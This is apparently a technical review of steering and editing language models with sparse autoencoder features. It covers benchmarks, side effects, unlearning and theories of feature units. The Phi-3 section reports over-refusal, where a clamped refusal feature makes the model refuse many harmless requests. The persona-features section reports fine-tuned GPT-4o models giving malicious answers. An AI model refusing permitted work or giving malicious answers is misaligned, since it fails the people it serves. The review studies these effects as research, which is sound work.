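Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with human-written ones. They ran Gemma 2 9B on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports. Users of these forums tag their posts by topic, and Jørgensen and Hansen looked for features that fire on posts with a particular tag.

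For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature fires. If this share is above a threshold τ, the feature "predicts" the tag. They tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and scored each pair of feature and tag by

F = max over τ of 2TP / (2TP + w FP + FN)

TP is the number of tagged posts that the feature predicts correctly, FN is the number of tagged posts it misses, and FP is the number of untagged posts on which it predicts the tag anyway. With w = 1, this is the standard F1 score. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used

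w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

where π is the share of posts that have the tag and π₀ is 0.001. This weight makes the score behave as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, whatever the real share.

Suppose 100 of a forum's 10,000 posts are tagged "baseball", so w is about 10.1. At a low threshold, a feature correctly identifies 80 of the tagged posts but also predicts the tag on 20 others. At a high threshold, it identifies only 50 but makes just one false prediction. F1 is higher at the low threshold (0.80 versus 0.66), while the weighted score is higher at the high threshold (0.62 versus 0.42). The weighting therefore favours features that fire often in posts about a topic and rarely elsewhere, which is close to the strict selectivity that rare tasks require.

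Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags with at least 50 posts, dropped features with an output score below 0.001, and took the 50 best pairs. They clamped each feature at 20 strengths on 20 AxBench instructions. They repeatedly chose the strength using 15 of the instructions and measured the score on the other five.

In several forums, the average score was about the same as AxBench's figure for LoRA. Prompting for the same topics scored higher. The method also worked at layer 17 and on four forums that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop it, so its success was not just the result of tuning it to one set of features. But they did not manage to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope features.

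Removing the output-score filter made only a modest difference, so matching on when features fire was enough to find many that steer well. This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing better detectors didn't help. The results probably differ because Wu's team started from a fixed concept and had to use the best feature available for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen started from all the features and tags and kept the pairs that matched best. Their result shows that an SAE contains many features that steer well towards simple topics, but not how likely we are to find one for a topic chosen in advance.

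### Whether the comparisons are fair

The three sets of scores come from different concepts, and the researchers put different amounts of effort into choosing strengths.

| | Wu and colleagues | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 per layer, from automatic labels | The same, minus those that fail the filter | The 50 best matches between features and tags |
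| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 14 | 20 |
| Instructions used to choose the strength | 5 | 5 | 15 |

Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen say instead that AxBench used one strength for all features, and they present tuning each feature separately as an improvement. The difference is that Jørgensen and Hansen tried more strengths and used more instructions to choose between them.

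Their higher scores probably come mostly from the choice of features and topics rather than from this extra effort. When they steered with 100 random features, using the features' public labels and apparently the same procedure, they got scores close to AxBench's.

Topics such as baseball are also easier to write about than many of the automatic labels, which can be long and vague. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics too, and LoRA might well have, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not train it on them. Their comparison with prompting, in which prompting did better, is fairer because both methods were tested on the same topics.

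SAE features were attractive partly because steering with them was supposed to need no labeled examples, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed thousands of tagged posts to find theirs. One collection of posts can serve many topics, whereas LoRA needs new examples for each concept. However, Wu and colleagues estimate that generating the 144 examples for a concept costs less than a cent.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for products, even when the features are labeled correctly. They call it "an exercise in *controlled* damage" and consider it useful mainly in research, where it can confirm that a label describes what a feature does.

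### Using features to discover concepts instead

In *Position* (2025), Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on known concepts and argue that they are good at discovering unknown ones. If we already know which concept we want to detect or add, we can collect examples of it and train something for that purpose. An SAE is more useful when we don't yet know the concept, such as an unexpected cue that biases a model's answers.

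Google DeepMind's 2025 results fit the first half of this argument. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs help detect harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training prompts. Linear probes needed less compute and worked better, and this result contributed to the team's decision to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

The second half of the argument is less secure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) first got promising results using SAEs to find misleading correlations and low-quality datasets, tasks that are closer to discovery. They then got similar results with simple methods that do not use SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on artificial data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE that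 misses so many features could still reveal something useful, but failing to find a concept in it would be very weak evidence that the model lacks that concept.

These results don't settle whether features are useful for editing, because Smith's team tested detection. In AxBench, linear probes were much better than SAE features at detection but worse at steering. SAE features still did worse than other steering methods in that benchmark, so their advantage over probes is not a strong argument for using them.

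Editing a task also involves both known and unknown concepts. We know which task we want to change, but usually not what the model uses to do it. For example, the Gemma feature labeled as being about flowers also fired on viral replication. Someone training a probe for virology would have had no reason to look for that feature.

### Side effects of features related to bias

AxBench penalises an edit that makes the model ignore the instruction, but it doesn't test whether the model can still solve problems or answer factual questions. Anthropic tested this in its 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, steering with 29 features related to social bias and political views and measuring each feature's effect on tests of bias, political opinion and knowledge.

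The model kept its general knowledge at moderate steering strengths, but the features also affected subjects outside their labels. For example, raising the steering factor of a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 increased measured age bias by 13%, more than the 10% increase in gender bias. The increase in gender bias was also surprising, because a label such as "gender bias awareness" might lead someone to raise the feature to reduce bias.

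Political features behaved similarly. Raising a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. A feature about immigration increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic suggests that the model may link these positions internally. If it does, the effect on immigration reflects associations the model learned from people's writing, and a cleaner SAE might not remove it.

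Two features with broad labels, impartiality and multiple perspectives, gave better results. Raising them tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias in the BBQ test. At a factor of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without reducing accuracy.

All 29 features concerned bias or politics, so we don't know how much an unrelated feature would have changed the same scores. Anthropic also tried using a few prompts instead of feature steering on the abortion and immigration questions, and found comparable side effects. Shifting related opinions along with the intended one may therefore be a general problem in steering a model's views, not one specific to SAE features.

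### Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini

The damage was much worse when O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests. They found candidate features by looking at which ones fired while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped candidates to an activation of 12, one at a time, and chose the one that raised refusals most consistently on 250 other prompts.

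The table shows the effects of clamping this feature and of a system prompt that tells the model to consider safety. All figures are percentages. The attacks in the fourth column build up to a harmful request over several turns.

| Method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Successful multi-turn attacks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
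| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

Clamping the feature to 10 increased refusals of harmful requests by 32 points and refusals of harmless ones by 35. The edit made the model more likely to refuse in general, but hardly improved its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The system prompt had the same problem. On a separate set of harmless requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python process, the model refused 55% with the prompt and 46% with the feature clamped to 12.

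The losses in knowledge and mathematics are harder to explain, because the team found no refusals among the benchmark answers. The steered model answered wrongly, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than the other options. O'Brien's team then clamped a feature for philosophy, which has no obvious connection with safety, and accuracy fell even further on some tests. In one answer, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The team concluded that feature steering in general causes the losses, rather than a conflict between safety and ability.

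Clamping may cause much of the damage, because it also raises the feature throughout a mathematics question, where the feature would normally be off. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. This would protect harmless requests, but the classifier, not the feature, would be distinguishing them from harmful ones. To test whether the lost accuracy depends on which features are chosen, we would also need to push the activations equally far in random directions.

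Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar result to Phi-3. Clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 raised refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 80%, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 68% to 59%.

### Auto Steer against prompting

A newer comparison, *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), tested Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that chooses several SAE features automatically. Given a description such as "be funny", Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises the values to which it sets those features. The paper tested 14 behaviours while the models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o mini rated each answer out of 5 for how well it showed the behaviour and out of 5 for coherence.

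| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1 |
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9 |
| Llama 70B, no steering | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5 |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4 |
| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0 |

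Auto Steer changed the behaviour more than prompting did, but accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on the smaller model and 12 on the larger one, compared with no steering. On the 8B model, accuracy was 61% when Auto Steer made the answers concise and 32% when it made them humorous. Academic questions already tend to get concise answers, so steering towards concise answers had less to change.

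Some of the lost accuracy comes from answers that broke the required format, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the tag that marks the model's choice. They report that such answers were usually also incoherent, so fixing the format alone would probably not have made many of them correct.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. But their prompts hardly changed the behaviour, with gains of 0.20 on the 8B model and 0.02 on the 70B one, and a method with so little effect will also preserve accuracy. A fairer test would use more forceful prompts and weaker feature edits, and compare accuracy where both change the behaviour equally. The study does show that the features and strengths Auto Steer chooses are unsafe for work that requires correct answers.

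### Choosing the output language

Features have done better at controlling which language a model writes in. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models from two families. In translation, steering produced the intended language 92% of the time on average, and prompting did slightly better on both language control and text quality. In question answering, steering controlled the language better than prompting, and combining the two gave the best language control and the best answers.

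LangFIR showed a similar split, with prompting working better for translation and features working better for question answering. A translation prompt that names the target language describes the whole task, so models understandably follow it well. In question answering, the instruction about language competes with the question and with any text in another language.

Feature edits may also be unusually well suited to controlling which language a model answers in. Every word of the answer should be in that language, so the same edit is appropriate at every token. Reasoning varies more from token to token, which may be why CorrSteer lowered scores on school mathematics.

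### Removing hazardous knowledge

All the edits so far were meant to add something to the output. In 2024, Farrell and colleagues tried to make a model forget hazardous biology, using questions from WMDP. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. These made up 13.5% of the biology questions for the first Gemma 2B chat model.

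One feature they studied fires on text about evolution and natural selection. They tested it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, where it fires mainly at the correct answer. Ablating the feature had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 0.99. They then set the feature to increasingly negative values wherever it fired. The probability of the correct answer started to fall at around −10, and by about −20 the model was almost certain of a wrong option. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the value went below −30.

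The model therefore didn't need this feature to answer, and the edit worked only by pushing the feature's activation to values it never normally takes. The edit may have disrupted the answer without removing the knowledge behind it. The edited model answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the same four options. For other features and questions, the number of orders with incorrect answers ranged from 2 to 24.

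Farrell's team then tested whether the direction of the push mattered. Whenever a chosen biology feature fired, they pushed the activation along a random feature's direction instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked as well as the biology features' own directions. In that model, the features apparently served mainly to detect biology questions, and almost any large push at those tokens spoiled the answer.

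To remove more topics, Farrell and colleagues edited 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with the fine-tuning method RMU. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge. When the amount removed was the same, feature editing hurt performance more on questions about history, geography, computer science and human ageing, but raised prediction loss on ordinary web text less. They concluded that SAEs or the editing methods would have to improve before features could match fine-tuning.

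Features did better in a later comparison, where CRISP, which uses them to guide changes to the weights, outperformed RMU. That result supports using features to choose what to remove, but it doesn't support the run-time edits that Farrell's team tested. The team's tests also didn't measure damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology, where we would expect the most damage.

### Persona features

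For some problems, a feature is useful because it affects many tasks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code. These models also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to their training. The researchers compared SAE feature values before and after fine-tuning and found several features that seemed to represent characters or personas. The most influential one was for a toxic persona. Raising it in the original model produced malicious answers, and lowering it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common.

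The toxic-persona feature would do badly on any test of whether it is specific to one task. Fine-tuning had changed the model's answers on many subjects, so an edit confined to code would have left most of the problem in place. The researchers also didn't know in advance which concept to look for, so this is a good example of the kind of discovery that Peng and colleagues recommend.

Changing a model's behavior broadly is different from damaging its capabilities. Someone who lowers the toxic-persona feature wants the model's answers to change on every subject, but also wants it to stay as good at mathematics. They have to test its mathematical ability separately.

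## Why dictionary units may not match capabilities

Editing one task without affecting others would be easiest if an SAE's features matched the model's capabilities. SAE training gives us no reason to expect this, because the loss only rewards reconstructing the activations with few active features. If one feature for a combination of concepts gives a lower loss than a separate feature for each concept, training favours the combined feature.

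### Two concepts in one feature

Suppose concept A is arithmetic and concept B is the layout of a worked solution. Their directions are at right angles, and each concept adds 1 along its own direction when it is present. Out of 100 tokens, 90 have both concepts, 5 have only A and 5 have only B. The table compares three dictionaries under an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active feature.

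| Dictionary | Active features, all tokens | Squared error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 190 | 0 | 190λ |
| One joint feature | 100 | 5 | 5 + 100λ |
| Joint feature, A and B | 100 | 0 | 100λ |

The joint feature points halfway between the two directions. It reconstructs (1, 1) exactly but turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5), a squared error of 0.5. It still has a lower loss than the two separate features when λ is above 0.056. A dictionary that can hold all three features has the lowest loss, and its separate features fire on only 10 of the 100 tokens.

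In either of the last two dictionaries, a search for arithmetic features would probably rank the joint feature first, and ablating it would remove the layout as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if the two concepts never occurred apart, no method based only on rebuilding activations could reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Training also favours concepts that contribute a lot to the activations, whether or not they matter for the task. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, write the reconstruction loss for uncorrelated concepts as

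L = Σ E_j (1 − C_j)

where E_j is the average squared size of concept j's contribution, its "energy", and C_j is the share of it that the SAE captures. They measured this in a Qwen model trained to answer questions about invented authors. The three strongest directions in background text had 329 times as much energy as the three strongest directions left in text about the target authors once the background ones were gone. At that ratio, capturing another 0.3% of the background lowers the loss as much as capturing the target completely. What remained was not purely knowledge about the authors, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

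### Splitting and absorption

In splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small SAE is divided among several features in a larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give an example from an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. They looked in SAEs of different sizes for the feature that best detects the prefix "a". The table shows how often this feature fired for four longer prefixes.

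| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, three narrower features had largely replaced the "a" feature, firing on 87% of the "ab" cases, 89% of "ap" and 78% of "as". A task set containing only the "a" feature would miss most of these cases. One way to recover them is to add the feature's neighbours to the task set, as neighbour-integrated selection does.

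Larger SAEs can combine concepts as well as split them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one and found that features of the large SAE were often combinations of features found in a smaller SAE. They also inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had lacked that information, while others could only replace features it already had.

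The "a" feature in the middle SAE also resembles absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire where a narrower one does. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a feature that seems to track cities in the United States but doesn't fire on New York or Detroit, where a feature for the particular city fires instead. The sparsity penalty explains this, because if the New York feature's direction already includes the direction for US cities, the SAE can represent both with one active feature instead of two.

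Absorption can make an incomplete edit look complete. If we ablated the feature for US cities and tested the model only on Boston and Denver, we would not notice that the model could still identify New York as an American city. Ablating the New York feature would remove this information, but also everything else the feature encodes about the city. A rule that selects only features that fire on at least 90% of the task's prompts might miss the general feature if New York came up often enough.

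### Hedging

An SAE with too few features tends to mix correlated concepts, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. They demonstrated this by training a single-feature SAE on activations made from two concepts. Concept A was present a quarter of the time, and concept B appeared only with A, in one fifth of A's cases. The feature included B at about a quarter of A's weight, when ideally it would have tracked A alone.

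Mixing some of B into the feature for A lowers the squared error because the feature reconstructs part of B when B is present and adds only a little unwanted B when it isn't. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this case, since the mixed feature fires no more often than a pure one would. When A and B tended to occur apart, the feature contained a negative amount of B.

A set of mixed features selected for a task can contain the right concepts and still cause side effects. Clamping the mixed feature from 0 to 10 would move the activation by about 9.7 along A and 2.4 along B. If A were the target task and B a related one, the edit would change both, even if every selected feature had an accurate label.

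Chanin's team measured hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 features to each and continuing the training. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones took over, the old features' directions should shift more along the new features' directions than along random ones. This shift appeared at every SAE size tested, from 128 to 65,536 features, and was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer.

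Absorption gets worse as SAEs get wider and hedging gets worse as they get narrower, so changing the width mostly trades one fault for the other. Matryoshka SAEs have the same tradeoff, because the small first group of features that reduces absorption is itself a very narrow SAE and so has more hedging.

### Concepts that get no feature

Rare concepts may not get any feature, even a mixed one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered less than 10%. All four found almost exclusively the most common features.

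When every feature was equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3. The two designs follow nearly the same rule, except that BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token. Small differences in training can therefore determine whether an SAE finds the right units. TopK's advantage did not carry over to tests on a real model.

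Anything the features don't capture stays in the reconstruction error, which the standard edit doesn't change. Leaving the error out isn't a good solution either. When Zehavi and colleagues replaced activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model got worse on the text they wanted to protect, even before they removed any features.

### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features, which we wouldn't expect if features were the model's own units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features between seeds. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to break up activations rather than a complete list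 of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer to measure how often each feature recurs. They counted a feature as present in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature was present in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but their SAEs had eight times as many features, and they also compared the encoders.

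The table compares SAE designs with similar numbers of active features. A feature counts as "stable" if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" if it reappeared in at most 5%.

| Design | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that reconstructed the activations best were the least reproducible. More training improved reproducibility only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

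Unstable features matter less to the model than stable ones. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less, even when the team removed four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. Instability is probably not a problem for a task set made mostly of stable features, but it may be for a task that depends on rare details.

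The amount of training data also affects which features appear. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder both matched the same reference feature with cosine similarity above 0.7. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B.

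| Training tokens | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

SAEs trained on 25 million tokens or more preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference SAE did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the features are reproducible. In one pair of moderately similar features, the one from the small training set responded to medical words, while its counterpart in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

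Ghosh and colleagues did not report how well two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would match, so we can't tell how close 29% is to the best possible result. Two of their three example pairs had the same index in both SAEs. This suggests the runs started from the same initial weights, in which case different seeds would probably have given lower figures.

Matching scores also need a baseline, since some directions will be similar by chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses random dictionaries as the baseline. With limited training, the similarity between SAEs was within 1.5% of this baseline, although their reconstruction seemed to have converged.

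Two features may do different things even if their directions closely match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares SAE features with known features in artificial data. In a deliberately poor SAE, one feature's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true one, but its encoder never fired when the true feature was present alone, so ablating it would have had no effect.

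### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

Korznikov's team also asked how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it learned. They built three kinds of SAE with a restricted component:

- With a frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and never change, while the encoder is trained as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
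- With a frozen encoder, the weights that detect each feature are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept, and editing is the overall RAVEL score.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
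| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing, but each is much worse on the other task. Across models, layers and designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

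The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A unit-length direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part of length 0.6. With a stricter limit of 0.95, where the learned part is at most 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That score is harder to attribute to what the decoder learned, and it is barely below the fully trained SAE's.

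Some of these small gaps may reflect the tests rather than the SAEs. In his audit, Chanin found that a difference between two single runs of this kind of probing test must reach 0.035 to be trusted, and the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that. A newer version with 113 datasets instead of 5 can detect differences of 0.004. Repeating the comparison with that version would show whether training gives a small advantage or none. RAVEL has a different weakness, because its mask can choose among about 74,000 features, and a random dictionary of that size may well contain a useful combination.

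Other evidence shows that SAEs do learn something about the model. In Gerasimov's experiments, reproducibility clearly separated trained models from random ones, since most features of a random GPT-2 did not reappear with a new seed. On artificial data, a trained TopK dictionary scored 0.87 for similarity to the true features, compared with 0.30 for a random dictionary (*Stop Probing, Start Coding*, 2026). Good feature descriptions are not evidence of such learning, because Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found them for random models too, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

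Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. For task editing, their results mean that a successful edit doesn't prove that the chosen features are units of the model. Making the same edit with a frozen-decoder SAE would show how much the learned directions contribute.

### Training an SAE to separate a target

If ordinary training doesn't separate tasks, we can add a loss term that separates them. In September 2026, Zehavi and colleagues introduced SCALPEL, an SAE for removing information about one author from a model. SCALPEL uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors.

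They first rewrite each target text in several ways while keeping its names, dates and titles. The SAE has two blocks of features, one for structure that texts share and one for the target, and an additional loss shapes the second block. For each token, this loss is

−log(A⁺ / (A⁺ + A⁻))

A⁺ is the sum of exp(similarity/τ) over tokens from texts about the same author, and A⁻ is the same sum over background tokens. Suppose τ = 0.5 and there is one token of each kind. If the same-author token has a similarity of 0.9 and the background token 0.1, the loss is 0.18. If both have a similarity of 0.9, the loss rises to 0.69. Training therefore makes the codes for one author similar to each other and different from those of the background.

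The method chooses features from the target block by dividing each feature's average contribution on the target by its average on the background. It then subtracts each chosen feature's contribution wherever it fires. The reported results on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models are much better than those with ordinary SAEs and competitive with those of methods that change the weights, including RMU.

The separation holds even on closely related content, at least in this setting. TOFU's fictitious authors were all generated by the same process and split at random, so the texts to forget and the texts to keep share a style and question format. But the additional loss also used background examples from the authors to keep, so authors that the SAE had never seen would be a harder test.

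Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to image generation in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*. An earlier SAE method that removed "Dogs in Cartoon style" also damaged images of flowers in that style, because the two concepts shared features. Their method, SAEParate, labels each combination of style and object as a separate concept and trains the SAE to give different combinations different codes, even when they share a style or object.

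On a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, the method removed cartoon dogs with little effect on cartoon flowers or on dogs drawn in ink. Its advantage over earlier methods was largest when the target and protected concepts were most alike. It also did better than those methods on concepts not in its training data.

Both methods require someone to decide in advance what to separate. They can make features more specific to a chosen target, which is useful for editing, but the boundary comes from the labels and may not exist in the model. The approach may also be harder to apply to a capability such as arithmetic. Facts about a single author are easy to list, but the additional loss could separate arithmetic from other text by format and vocabulary alone.

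### The theory of atomic features

In October 2026, Peng and colleagues proposed that models do have natural units and that many of the faults of SAEs come from training them with too few features or too few active ones. The theory starts from the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms":

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each atom has a direction a_i and a value z_i(x) that depends on the text. At most K of the M values are above zero for any text, and the directions overlap little enough that we can work out the values from the sum of all z_i(x) a_i.

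These units would not be arbitrary, because of the following theorem. If texts cover every combination of K atoms at varied strengths, no comparable dictionary can rebuild all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features, and any smaller dictionary needs at least 2K active features on some texts. The arithmetic example does not meet the condition on strengths, because both concepts always had a value of 1. If their strengths varied independently, the joint feature could no longer rebuild both exactly.

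Peng's team illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". If trees and sidewalks appear separately often enough, separate words are more efficient.

Real SAEs have far fewer features than there are atoms, so a second theorem covers SAEs of limited size. An SAE with m features, trained close to the optimum with suitable sparsity, recovers atom i if

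p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where p_i is the share of texts that contain the atom, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the SAE grows, T(m) shrinks, and the SAE recovers rarer atoms while keeping the common ones.

The team tested three predictions on two embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features:

- Features of small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every one of five larger SAEs.
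- SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.
- Large SAEs should contain both general and narrow features. For prefixes, places and species, SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes.

The return of the "a" feature in the largest SAE illustrates the third prediction. Peng and colleagues explain such cases using three atoms, one each for pets, dogs and cats. An SAE with room for one feature learns a mixture that fires on all pets. With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn all the atoms. When the team let the smaller SAEs use more active features, the "a" feature no longer disappeared, so strict sparsity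 may cause more splitting than dictionary size does. This also fits the view that the sparsity penalty causes absorption.

On this theory, a feature that persists in larger SAEs and reappears with different training data is a good candidate for a true unit. Peng's team found a poor candidate in a small SAE, a feature that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They showed that it was approximately a combination of several features from their largest SAE.

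The 70% figure is consistent with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found across seeds, because a small SAE contains mostly common features, which are also the most likely to reappear with a new seed. But all the tests used embedding models, and Peng and colleagues say the residual stream of ordinary language models is a natural next step. They also had to use the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, because nobody can observe the real ones.

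Even if atoms exist, they may not correspond to capabilities. An atom for dogs would be useful for naming breeds, translating a story about a dog and answering a question about pets. Even with a perfect dictionary, changing an atom to control one task would therefore have side effects on other tasks that need the same atom.

### Groups of features as units

Several of these findings suggest editing groups of features rather than single ones. A group that includes the feature for US cities and the features for individual cities would cover the cases that the general feature misses because of absorption. Groups can also be more reproducible than single features. Gerasimov's team found that the unstable features of one SAE together covered nearly the same subspace as those of another, although the individual directions differed.

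An experiment with artificial data shows how SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but a feature learned from the plane reappeared in other SAEs only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe a plane, and the SAEs had learned different sets.

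Korznikov and colleagues doubt that using features in groups overcomes the SAE's weaknesses. When a probe used five features instead of one, fully trained SAEs still led the best partly random ones by only 3% to 8%. However, in three of the four comparisons on Gemma, the lead was larger with five features than with one. This is weak evidence that training organises features in groups better than it isolates them.

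Some concepts, such as dates and colours, seem to lie along curves instead of single directions. Peng and colleagues argue that features whose values rise and fall together can produce such curves, and they recovered the curves for both from small groups of features. On that view, the group is the right unit for editing a date, even though each feature in it is real.

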